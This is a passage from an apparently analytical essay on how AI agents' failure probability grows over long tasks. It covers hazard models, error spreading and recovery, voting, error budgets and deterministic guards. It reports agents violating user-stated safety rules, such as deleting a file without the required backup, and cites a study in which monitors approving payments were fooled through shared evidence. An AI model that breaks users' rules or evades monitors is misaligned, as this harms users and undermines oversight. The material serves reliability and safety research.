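Assuming a fourfold ratio also favors the claim, because the tasks differ by more than that in human time. A task of 30 minutes or more is at least six times as long as one of five minutes or less, and a task of two hours or more is at least 24 times as long. Raising each model's success rate on short tasks to the 24th power gives an average predicted success rate of about 9% on the longest tasks, but the models succeeded on 52.1%.

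The average over all three domains hides a difference between software and document tasks. The paper's partial-credit score falls from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. Human time is also a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The last two averages therefore don't show that the success rate has levelled off.

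*Beyond pass@1* also recommends splitting a long task into short segments and restarting the agent at each boundary. It estimates that this could raise Qwen3 30B's success rate on the longest tasks from 34.3% to its short-task rate of 75.8%. But the whole task succeeds only if every segment does. With four independent segments, the rate would be 0.758^4, or 33%, slightly lower than without splitting. Splitting helps only if something else changes too, such as having someone check each segment and the agent redo any that failed.

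### Many tasks compared, or one run followed

None of these curves shows how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. METR records whether the agent succeeded at the end, and its curve compares one-hour tasks with different tasks that take eight hours. Hamilton interprets a shape parameter below 1 to mean that agents get better during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that such a comparison can't distinguish a hazard that falls during each task from differences between the tasks.

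When tasks differ in difficulty, average success rates can make the hazard seem to fall as a task goes on, even if it is constant on every task. For example, suppose easy and hard tasks are equally common at every length, and an agent succeeds on 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 30% of hard ones. If the hazard is constant within each kind, the success rates on two-hour tasks are the squares of these, 81% and 9%. The average success rate then drops from 60% at one hour to 45% at two hours. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, it would have dropped to 36%.

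As with the fleets of agents in the third section, selection alone can produce the whole effect. METR's curve with β = 1, which is 1/(1 + t/h), is the average of constant-hazard curves whose failure rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Every Weibull curve with a shape below 1 is also an average of constant-hazard curves. Hamilton's results are therefore compatible with Ord's original model holding within every task, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote.

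Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each of these tasks had a 50% success rate, the agent would succeed on all six attempts at only 1.6% of them.

Long tasks may also be harder from the start. In *Beyond pass@1*, the share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, it rose from 2% to 11%. *Beyond pass@1* attributes this to errors that lead to further errors. But if long tasks were short tasks with more work added at the end, the first subtask should be about as easy in both. Either long tasks have bigger first subtasks, or their early work is harder.

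Differences in difficulty also make it risky to use a time horizon to predict F(n). Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Its chance of succeeding on all of ten randomly drawn 70-minute tasks is 0.8^10, or 11%, while its chance on a single task ten times as long is about 50%. Under Ord's model, the two chances would be equal. METR warns that 1,000 one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because its long tasks are coherent pieces of work that people can't simply divide up. Drawing ten tasks also gives ten chances of getting a hard one, as with the fresh draws in the last section.

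Running each task repeatedly can help separate the two explanations, as the full title of *Within-task hazards of AI agents* indicates. In the example with two kinds of task, a tester who ran every task many times would see success rates of 90% and 30% on one-hour tasks, and 81% and 9% on two-hour tasks. Each two-hour rate is the square of a one-hour rate, which points to a constant hazard. This reasoning assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths.

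Researchers can also record when events happen within a run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) records the first step at which an agent makes a "claim", an action that ends the run, and estimates the hazard separately for each step. The hazard at step 15 is estimated only from runs that reached step 15, although those runs may be less prone to a claim than average. The experiment stops at step 20, so if half the runs were still going by then, researchers could not tell from the data whether the agent would never make a claim in those runs or would certainly make one by step 2,000.

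## Errors that spread and errors that are corrected

An agent that misreads a figure in a file may use the wrong figure in its next ten steps, or it may notice the mistake and read the file again. The constant-hazard formula doesn't account for either possibility. Errors that spread can shorten a run and repairs can lengthen it, but a steady rate of repair is not enough to keep the failure probability bounded.

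### How often one error follows another

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* measures how errors cluster in real runs. Its software-engineering runs average 28 steps, and its computer-use runs, in which agents work in a terminal, average 33. Each step is labeled correct or incorrect. A step is incorrect if the agent commits to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that leads away from any path to a solution. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and their agreement on its location was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

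| Domain | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

The paper concludes that a wrong step makes the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. The percentages alone don't show that one error causes the next. They could also arise if the task were far too hard in 12% of software runs, with the agent getting each step wrong with probability 0.404, independently of the others, and the agent never erred in the remaining 88%. Pooling all the steps would then give the same error rates, 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, although no error had any effect on the next step.

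Repeated actions also inflate the second column. They are among the most common mistakes in the data, and an agent that sends the same useless command three times has three steps labeled incorrect for what is arguably one error.

### Planting errors in the history

To find out whether errors cause further errors, researchers have to insert errors themselves. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task simple enough for small models. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

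The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest update, so a wrong total inherited from the history did not count against the model. If the planted total was 40 and the next number was 5, the right answer was 45, even if the total should have been 37.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. The researchers set that share and kept the task the same, so the result supports a causal claim in a way that the labelled runs do not. The design also separates the effect of errors from that of a long history. With an entirely correct history, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. The largest models still became less accurate when the history contained errors.

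The effect did not appear in Qwen3 "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers, or that they work out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. Most current agents run on thinking models, so the effect may not apply to them. But adding numbers is an unusually easy task to start afresh, and an agent that has built a program on a mistaken assumption can't undo the mistake by ignoring its previous answers.

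Wang and colleagues sort further evidence in the same way. When the same models repeated the same tasks, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous call had been unusual. They accept this as a natural experiment because neither the task nor the model varied. They are more cautious about a finding that GPT-4's file edits in programming tasks eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit, because difficult edits are more likely both to fail at first and to keep failing.

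### Whether clustering helps or hurts

The idea that spreading errors are bad for an agent is compatible with the first section's case, in which failures that cluster in bad sessions make long chains of steps more likely to succeed. The two claims are based on comparing the agent with different alternatives, as three agents that each do a 28-step task can illustrate.

| Chance that a step is wrong | Expected wrong steps in 28 | Chance of at least one wrong step |
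|---|---|---|
| Always 3.0% | 0.84 | 57% |
| 3.0% after a correct step, 40.4% after a wrong one | 1.31 | 57% |
| Always 4.7% | 1.31 | 74% |

When errors cluster but their average number stays the same, more runs have none. The agents in the last two rows make the same number of errors on average, but the errors of the agent in the middle row come in bunches, so its chance of making at least one in a run is 57% instead of 74%.

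The agents in the first two rows have the same error rate until their first error. After that, the second agent is more likely to make further errors, which raises its expected total from 0.84 to 1.31. Both agents have a 57% chance of at least one error, because what happens after the first error cannot affect whether it occurs. If any wrong step counts as a failure, and the error rate before the first error is fixed, spreading increases later errors but does not change F(n).

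So a tester who knows only the average error rate will overestimate F(n) if errors spread. The reason the errors cluster also matters. In the earlier example, where 12% of tasks are far too hard, the chance of at least one wrong step in 28 is only 12%, although the pooled error rates after correct steps and after wrong steps are the same as in the middle row.

Usually, though, people care about a failure such as a deleted database, rather than a single wrong step. Errors made before that failure can spread and raise F(n).

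### A model with recovery

Wang and colleagues model a run as being in one of three states: clean, contaminated (it contains an error that the agent has not repaired) or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. A failed run stays failed. They chose q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 for illustration and did not estimate them from any agent.

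The expected number of steps to failure follows from two equations. Let T be the expected number starting from a clean run and U the number starting from a contaminated one. A clean run takes 1/q steps on average to become contaminated, so

T = 1/q + U.

A contaminated run uses up one step, after which it is clean with probability r, still contaminated with probability 1 − r − b, or finished:

U = 1 + rT + (1 − r − b)U.

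Solving these gives

T = 1/q + 1/b + r/(qb),

which is 53.3 + 667r for the values above. The table also gives the probability of failure within 100 and 1,000 steps, with n counting steps instead of tasks. The highest possible r is 0.95, because a contaminated run fails the other 5% of the time.

| Recovery rate r | Expected steps to failure | F(100) | F(1,000) | Hazard in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
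| 0 | 53 | 89% | about 100% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 120 | 56% | 99.98% | 0.88% |
| 0.25 | 220 | 36% | 99% | 0.46% |
| 0.5 | 387 | 23% | 93% | 0.26% |
| 0.95 | 687 | 13% | 77% | 0.15% |

With r = 0.25, the agent survives four times as long on average as an agent that never recovers, because each contamination ends in failure with probability b/(r + b), or one in six. The agent can therefore expect to go through about six contaminations instead of one.

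But F(n) still goes to one in every row. A clean run can become contaminated at the next step and fail at the one after, with probability 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015, and a contaminated run is more likely than that to fail within two steps. So whatever state the run is in, its chance of failing in the next two steps is at least 0.0015. The chance of surviving 2m steps is therefore at most 0.9985^m, which shrinks to zero, as in the earlier argument from a lower bound on the hazard. Raising r lowers the hazard but does not make it decline over time. The hazard is zero at the first step, because a clean run cannot fail immediately, and then rises toward the value in the last column as some of the surviving runs become contaminated.

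To keep F(n) bounded in this model, the chance of a new error or the chance that an error turns into a failure has to shrink as the run goes on. For example, if the failure rate of contaminated runs at step k were 0.05/k², the hazards would add up to at most 0.082, and F(n) would stay below 8.2% even with no recovery. If nothing the agent could do in a contaminated state would cause the failure in question, b would be exactly zero, and so would F(n).

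Starting from a recovery rate of r = 0.25, doubling r raises the model's expected time to failure from 220 steps to 387, while halving b raises it to 407 and halving q raises it to 420. Wang and colleagues therefore put too much weight on r when they conclude that long-run survival in the model depends mainly on the recovery rate. A team should presumably work on whichever of the three is easiest to change.

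In the model, a run can also be contaminated without having failed. With no recovery, 11% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, but more than half of those are contaminated. With r = 0.25, 64% have not failed, and about 90% of those are clean.

### How often real agents recover

Agents often fail to repair their errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, after making a first mistake, an agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When it did notice, it was usually because of an error message. It caught a mistake when nothing was visibly broken in only about one run in seven.

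Results differed greatly between the two main domains. In runs with a mistake, software agents solved the task 72% of the time, although their reasoning did not identify the mistake in 76% of cases. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The paper attributes this difference to feedback. A failing test exposes a programming error and a passing test confirms the repair, whereas a terminal often gives no such confirmation. This explanation is plausible, though the tasks differ in other ways too. If it is right, r depends at least as much on the agent's surroundings as on the model.

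Wang and colleagues studied how recovery went wrong in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, such as a web page whose contents differed from what the agent believed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. They tried to respond to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the faulty information. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

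These numbers can't be used to estimate r. All 95 runs had failed, so the sample leaves out every run that an agent rescued. A language model, Claude, also did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues report no human check beyond a comparison with existing labels. The runs do help identify the kind of repair an agent needs. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have repeated it.

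In their adding task, Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total before each new addition. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks took up so much text that the models ran out of context sooner and then got much worse. Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Deleting old turns from the history worked better, since a model can't copy mistakes that are no longer in its context. That is easy when the model needs only the latest total to continue, but an agent halfway through a legal case or a software project needs its history.

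### Taking a vote

Another approach is to attempt each step several times to stop errors from entering the run. The idea goes back at least to 1956, when John von Neumann wrote about building reliable machines out of unreliable components.

Suppose a step has one right answer, and each attempt at it is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A majority vote over three attempts is wrong if two or three are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. This assumes that the wrong attempts all give the same answer. If they give different answers, the right answer can win with fewer votes. Adding more votes reduces the error quickly. The last column gives the number of steps at which the chance of at least one wrong step exceeds 50%.

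| Votes per step | Chance that the majority is wrong | Steps until F(n) passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 25 |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2,344 |
| 21 | 0.00014% | about 512,000 |

Every row still has a constant hazard, so F(n) goes to one in all of them. To keep F(n) bounded below one, the number of votes has to grow during the run, although it can grow very slowly. Once there are many votes, two more multiply the chance of a wrong majority by about 0.36. The stretch from step 10,001 to 100,000 has ten times as many steps as the stretch from 1,001 to 10,000. If the agent takes four more votes per step in the later stretch, each step has about 0.13 times the risk, so the whole stretch has 1.3 times the risk of the earlier one. If every tenfold stretch repeats this pattern, the total grows without limit. With six more votes each time, each step has about 0.047 times the risk and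 each stretch has less than half the risk of the one before, so the hazards have a finite sum.

An agent could take 11 votes on each of its first ten steps, 17 on each step up to the 100th, 23 up to the 1,000th and so on. By the millionth step it would take 41 votes. Its chance of ever getting a step wrong would be below 0.5%. The number of votes per step grows logarithmically, as Sandberg and Armstrong found for the number of backup copies.

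If the length of the run is known, the number of votes per step does not need to grow. With a fixed 33 votes per step, the chance of at least one wrong step in a million is 0.24%, and the run takes 33 million votes, compared with about 40 million for the growing scheme. The fixed scheme does worse only on longer runs, and over a billion steps its chance of at least one wrong step is 91%.

Taking a fixed number of votes is also wasteful, because most steps are settled early. Suppose the agent instead keeps making attempts until one of two possible answers is d votes ahead. The leading answer is then wrong with probability 1/(1 + 9^d), by the standard gambler's ruin calculation. With d = 7, this probability is about one in 4.8 million, nearly as low as with a majority vote of 25, and the agent needs only about nine votes on average. For F(n) to stay bounded, d still has to grow with the logarithm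 of the step number.

Wang and colleagues cite *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) as a case where a system, MAKER, completed a million steps by splitting the task into small pieces, detecting errors locally and voting. Without such methods, a model that is right on 99.9% of steps would have essentially no chance of doing this. But a system with a constant hazard of one in a million per step would have a 37% chance of a flawless million-step run, so one such run is no evidence that the hazard falls as the run goes on.

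An agent that can tell whether an attempt worked needs fewer attempts than one that relies on a majority vote, because it can retry until one succeeds and fails only if every attempt fails. With three attempts that each succeed 90% of the time, the chance of failure is 0.1%, compared with 2.8% for a majority vote. *Grounded Scaling* points out that retries usually come out of a limited budget. With 60 such attempts spread evenly across the steps, an agent completes a 20-step chain 98% of the time with three attempts per step, a 30-step chain 74% of the time with two, and a 60-step chain 0.2% of the time with one. The paper is right that such retries don't prevent the decline, but that is because the budget is fixed. If the number of attempts per step could grow with the logarithm of the step number, the chance of completing the chain would level off above zero.

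Retrying can also cause harm when the step acts on the outside world. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a benchmark in which an agent's action went through but the confirmation was lost. Simply retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Votes avoid this problem if the agent collects them before it acts.

### Mistakes that the voters share

These calculations all assume that attempts fail independently, but attempts by one model, like the backup copies, are likely to fail together. Suppose the 10% error rate includes a 1% chance that every attempt makes the same mistake, for instance because they all read the same outdated document. A majority of 11 is then wrong 1.02% of the time instead of 0.03%. Adding more votes can't bring this below 1%, so F(n) passes 50% by the 69th step however many votes are taken.

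Voting can fail even if the attempts are independent, because the model's most likely answer may be wrong on some steps. If the model is wrong 60% of the time on a step, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, a majority vote of 11 is wrong 75% of the time, and a very large vote is almost always wrong. For voting to keep F(n) bounded, the model has to favour the right answer on every step it ever meets, apart from a set of steps so rare that their probabilities have a finite sum. A low average error rate does not show that the model meets this condition.

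Sinha and colleagues tried voting on their adding task. At each turn they drew several answers from a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters and took the most common one, using about as much text in total as the model would need to reason through the problem once. Accuracy improved only marginally, much less than when the model reasoned step by step. They don't report how often the answers shared a mistake, but voting should have helped a lot if the errors had been independent and the right answer had been the most likely one.

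The same problem affects a second model that checks the first. Wang and colleagues write the probability that two checks both miss an error as the probability that the first misses it times the probability that the second misses it given that the first did. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if they were independent. If the second misses 60% of the errors that get past the first, they together miss 6%. When deciding whether to add a second check, the relevant measure is therefore the share of the first check's missed errors that it catches, rather than its overall accuracy.

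The remedy is to make the attempts depend on different things. Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes, which people can measure. Using different evidence may matter more. Wang and colleagues describe a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors worked through a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. They also cite an experiment that corrupted messages between agents. Groups arranged in a chain or a hierarchy then succeeded at only about 3% of tasks, while groups in which information could travel by another route succeeded at 53%.

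These measures make shared mistakes less likely but don't eliminate them. Every vote on a step depends on the same task description, and the program that counts the votes can also have a fault. If the chance of a shared mistake is one in a million per step, voting can get an agent through 10,000 steps with about a 1% chance of an error, which may be good enough for its owner. For F(n) to stay bounded in a run with no end, the chance of a shared mistake per step would have to keep shrinking, and adding more votes of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

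## Designs that aim to keep the total bounded

To keep F(n) bounded, an engineer has to keep the sum of the hazards finite. The engineer can divide a fixed amount of risk across decisions, have an ordinary program check each action, let the agent stop or ask for help, or remove each fault after it causes trouble. These designs limit different things, and some do not limit the chance of a first failure.

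### Rationing risk with an error budget

The case for rationing risk goes back to an argument about AI systems that rewrite their own code. Suppose such a system makes a billion changes to itself, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals. By the constant-hazard formula, at least one change will probably corrupt them. On this argument, a safe design can't add an independent chance of disaster with every change. It might instead use one fixed set of assumptions to prove that each change is safe, so that the proofs are mostly right or wrong together.

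Critics replied that the risk per change doesn't have to stay constant, since a system that gets better at checking its own changes could make each one safer than the last. This keeps the total risk bounded if the risk per change falls fast enough, which an error budget requires. The budget sets a total δ (delta), say 5%, and allows decision i a failure probability of at most δ/2^i, so the first decision gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. These allowances add up to 5%. F(n) can't exceed the sum of the hazards, so it stays at or below 5% for any number of decisions, whether or not they are independent.

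If each decision gets half the allowance of the one before, the allowance shrinks so quickly that, with a total budget of δ = 0.05, the 100th decision gets only 4 × 10^(−32). Giving decision k an allowance of δ/[k(k+1)] shrinks it more slowly and keeps the same total, since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1) and everything in the sum except the first 1 cancels. The 100th decision then gets about five in a million.

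A budget sets out how reliable each decision has to be, but something else has to make it that reliable.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after finding a formal proof that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and allocates an error budget across the tests. A failure here means adopting a change that doesn't improve the system's average score on a chosen evaluation.

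1. The system proposes a change and may screen it on development data.
2. It freezes the old version, the new version and the scoring rule.
3. Before seeing any new results, it sets aside the allowance for this attempt. It doesn't get the allowance back if the attempt fails or breaks off.
4. It scores both versions on fresh examples and adopts the new one only if the test passes at the allowed level.

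One form of the test works like a series of bets. The system starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fixed share of it, for example 20%, on each example. Its wealth grows by 20% if only the new version gets the example right and shrinks by 20% if only the old version does. If the change is not an improvement, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The system sets α to the attempt's allowance and adopts the change once its wealth reaches 1/α. With a 5% budget, this threshold is 40 on the first attempt, which takes at least 21 wins, and 2,200 on the tenth, which takes at least 43.

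At attempt k, a change that is not an improvement passes with probability at most the allowance for k, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The allowances for all attempts add up to at most δ, so the probability that any such change ever passes is also at most δ. This holds even if the system chooses later proposals based on earlier results.

The price is evidence. For a simpler test with a fixed number of examples, Wu and colleagues show that a good change passes with probability at least 1 − β if the number of examples exceeds

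(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²,

where μ is the true gain in average score and α the allowance. The table applies this to a gain of 5 percentage points, a 90% chance of passing and a 5% budget.

| Attempt k | Examples needed, allowance δ/[k(k+1)] | Examples needed, allowance δ/2^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 14,700 | 17,400 |
| 100 | 20,100 | 80,300 |
| 1,000 | 25,200 | 623,000 |

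With the gentler allowance, the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of k, as the number of votes did in the last section. Small gains take many more examples to confirm, because halving μ quadruples the number needed.

Wu and colleagues compared the budget with a fixed 5% test at every attempt, in simulations where they knew the true effect of each change. Over 40 rounds, the system adopted at least one change that was no improvement in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs under the fixed test, depending on the setting, and in at most 0.2% under the budget. But the budget also rejected many good changes. When improvements were weak, the system adopted 0.32 useful changes per run under the budget and 1.30 under the fixed test. Nearly all the wrong adoptions that the budget prevented were of changes that made no difference, rather than harmful ones.

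In another experiment, the system adjusted a program for numerical integration. When it relied on a quick screening alone, it adopted a harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs at the looser of two accuracy targets. The budget prevented all of these adoptions but required about nine times as many evaluations. The fixed test also prevented them all, with slightly fewer evaluations than the budget, so the budget seems the worse choice over 40 rounds. Its advantage is in the long run, because a system that keeps proposing useless changes and passes them at a steady rate is certain to adopt one eventually.

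### Why the changes may stop

If each attempt can gather only a limited amount of evidence, the budget eventually stops the system from changing. Wu and colleagues prove this in a 2026 revision of their paper. Suppose no test result is more than C times as likely under the change's real effect as it would be if the change made no difference. A test that passes useless changes with probability at most α then passes good ones with probability at most Cα. The values of α across all attempts add up to at most the budget δ, so the expected number of changes the system ever adopts is at most Cδ. With probability one, it adopts only finitely many changes, however many good ones it proposes.

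When each attempt consists of N win-or-lose observations, C is at most 2^N. With ten observations per attempt and a 5% budget, the expected number of changes adopted in an endless run is at most 51. With 512 observations, the cap in the simulations, this limit has 153 digits and no practical meaning. For other kinds of data, a cap on the number of observations may not limit C at all.

A system can avoid this result by collecting more evidence at each attempt, as in the table. It could also start a new 5% budget every year, but then the total chance of at least one wrong adoption would have no bound below one and could pass 50% after 14 years.

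A bigger problem is that the budget may cover the wrong event. Wu and colleagues note that it doesn't bound catastrophic losses in rare cases. An agent could adopt a change that raises its score from 90% to 92% but also makes it delete a database once in a million tasks. The budget also doesn't cover failures on ordinary tasks between changes. If an agent starts out failing one task in a thousand, F(n) still goes to one even when every change it adopts is a real improvement, unless the improvements reduce the hazard fast enough for its sum over all tasks to be finite.

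The test also needs a trustworthy scorer. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers a checker that gives the right verdict on any item at least two thirds of the time. A majority of N independent checks is then wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). About 67 checks would meet the allowance for the first attempt, and about 220 would meet it for the hundredth. But Lu points out that correlated calls to a model judge aren't independent, a limit that voting shares.

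### A deterministic check before each action

A program that inspects every action before the agent takes it can reduce the hazard to zero for the actions it covers, without needing a growing supply of evidence. Shen and colleagues tested such a guard on agents that break a safety rule because the user stated it much earlier.

The benchmark has 103 scenarios in four versions each, or 412 instances. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. After 84 messages of harmless conversation about subjects such as Kyoto's writers and Bauhaus buildings, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file. The user repeats the backup condition in one version but not in another. The other two versions differ in the same way but have a short history.

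Shen and colleagues count an event when, after the long conversation, the agent completes the task safely with the reminder but unsafely without it. They ran each scenario five times, for a total of 515 pairs of runs per model. GPT-5.5 had an event in 11.5% of its pairs, or about 59, and the other six models ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 12.4% of tasks unsafely after a long conversation without a reminder, but only 1% in each of the other three versions, so neither the long conversation nor the missing reminder did much harm on its own. The long conversations were only about 6,000 tokens, which is short for an agent that works all day.

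The guard uses a language model to read each message as it arrives and turn any lasting safety rule into a machine-readable condition. In the example, the file must be backed up successfully before it can be deleted, and a backup of a different file doesn't count. When the user starts or resumes a task, a language model decides which of the stored rules apply and adds them to the request. Then, before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the call with the active rules and blocks it if it is forbidden. If only a precondition is missing, the program makes the backup itself and checks the deletion again.

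| Model | Events without the guard | Events with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 8.9% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 6.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 3.3% |

The guard did this while still letting agents work. GPT-5.5 safely completed 94.0% of the tasks with it, up from 76.3%, and the other models improved too. The main drawback is the extra model calls, one for each user message and more when a task begins. On Qwen3.5-4B, the reminders alone reduced the event rate to 3.7%, and the program alone reduced it to 1.7%.

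Zero events in 515 pairs is strong evidence that the guard helps GPT-5.5, but only weak evidence that the hazard is zero. By the rule of three (three divided by the number of trials), the true rate could be nearly 0.6% even if all the pairs were independent, and they are actually five repeats of 103 scenarios. If the repeats added no information, a true rate of 0.5% would produce no events 60% of the time. At that rate, an agent would probably break a rule by its 139th opportunity.

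A claim that the hazard is zero must therefore rest on how the guard works. Shen and colleagues guarantee that no action that breaks a rule reaches the environment, but only if the earlier stages detect, translate and activate that rule correctly. Since the final check is the same program for every model, the remaining events in the table presumably come from rules that were missing, inactive or badly translated.

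Qwen3.5-4B's rate of 1.9% had a standard deviation of zero across the five runs, so exactly two of the 103 scenarios went wrong each time. They were probably the same two, which would mean the guard fails consistently in those scenarios rather than occasionally.

The guard also examines actions one at a time, and Shen and colleagues note that individually permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder and later make the folder public, which a rule about either action alone would miss.

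### Stopping and asking for help

Stopping an agent for good after a fixed number of tasks limits its total chance of failure. If it fails each task with probability 0.001 and stops after 100 tasks, F(n) never exceeds about 9.5%. Each task is as risky as before, but the agent does fewer of them. If the company starts a fresh copy for each further batch of 100 tasks, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tasks is 63%, the same as if the first agent had kept running.

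Zhong and Zhu therefore distinguish the guarantee that a system stays within safe limits indefinitely from the guarantee that it verifiably finishes its task within a finite time. A system that stalls can satisfy the first without the second. Stopping can itself be a failure, because an agent that halts halfway through moving records between databases may leave both incomplete.

Asking for help lets the work continue, and it is often possible when nothing else is safe. A result from Zhong and Zhu helps explain why. They prove that when software doesn't know which of several situations it is in, it can guarantee safety only if some single action is safe in all of them. Suppose the confirmation of an agent's payment gets lost. If the payment went through, retrying pays the bill twice, and if it didn't, giving up leaves the bill unpaid. Looking up the payment's status or asking someone who knows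 is safe in both cases, and the agent can then choose the right action.

But the agent has to ask on the right occasions. Suppose all its failures occur on tasks where it should have asked, and it learns to recognise 90% of these. Its hazard falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, so F(n) rises more slowly but still approaches one. Recognising such tasks may be difficult. Rabanser and colleagues found that on τ-bench, agents' stated confidence was little help in telling their good answers from their bad ones.

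An agent could keep F(n) bounded by reusing a person's answers to its questions. Suppose its requests fall into 200 types, and it asks a person the first time each type comes up and follows that answer from then on. It asks at most 200 questions however long it runs, so the share of tasks on which it needs help goes to zero. If each answer has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong and the agent otherwise makes no mistakes, F(n) can't exceed about 18%. A person who approved every task separately with the same error rate would have a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 tasks, and that chance would keep rising with more tasks.

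The agent in this example has to tell the types apart, and one answer has to be right for every request of a type. If one task in 1,000 looks like a familiar type but needs different treatment, the agent won't ask about it, and its hazard is constant again. The agent also applies any wrong answer to every later request of that type. If new types keep appearing, the agent has to keep asking questions, and each answer could be wrong.

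### Removing each fault once it shows itself

Most software improves because engineers fix the faults that users run into. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a limit on how unreliable such software can be after a given time in use. They assume that each fault causes failures at its own constant rate, that engineers remove a fault immediately after its first failure, and that removing one fault doesn't affect the others.

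A fault with failure rate λ is still present after time t with probability e^(−λt). Its average contribution to the failure rate at that time is therefore λe^(−λt). This is small if λ is large, because the fault has probably shown itself already, and also if λ is small, because the fault rarely matters. The worst case is λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(et), with e about 2.718. With N faults, the expected failure rate after time t is at most

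N/(et).

For ten faults, the bound is one failure per 272 hours after 1,000 hours of use, and one per 272,000 hours after a million. It doesn't depend on the faults' individual failure rates, so calculating it requires only an estimate of how many faults there are.

A bound proportional to 1/t is the borderline case from the second section, and its sum over an endless run is infinite. The expected number of failures is still finite. Engineers remove each fault after its first failure, so N faults cause at most N failures. The sum overstates this number because no fault can be at its worst at every moment.

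Fault removal does not change the chance of a first failure, as with the agent in the first section whose engineers repair it after it first fails. F(n) is the same as it would be without repairs, and it approaches one as n grows if there is even a single fault.

Repairing faults after they cause failures can keep the probability of an accident bounded if most failures don't cause accidents. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) assumes that each failure leads to a successful repair with probability p_fix and causes an accident with probability p_acc. A fault then causes 1/p_fix failures on average before it is repaired, so N faults cause at most N/p_fix failures and N × p_acc/p_fix accidents in expectation. His example is an aircraft system with one dangerous fault, a 10% chance of repair after each failure and a 0.1% chance that a failure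 causes an accident. If the airlines ground the fleet during each repair attempt, the expected totals over an unlimited time are ten failures and 0.01 accidents, so the probability of any accident is at most 1%. If aircraft keep flying during repairs that take three months, the probability is about 2%.

This doesn't help when the first failure is itself the accident, such as a deleted database. But a deterministic check could supply the warnings. If a guard blocks and logs 999 of every 1,000 forbidden deletions an agent attempts, engineers have a good chance of finding the cause before one gets through.

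Early users are exposed to more failures because they use the software while it still has most of its faults. Bishop acknowledges that the risk may be higher when a system is new, and that regulators did not accept this type of argument at the time. He suggests using the argument as a backup in case a claim that the critical parts have no faults turns out to be wrong.

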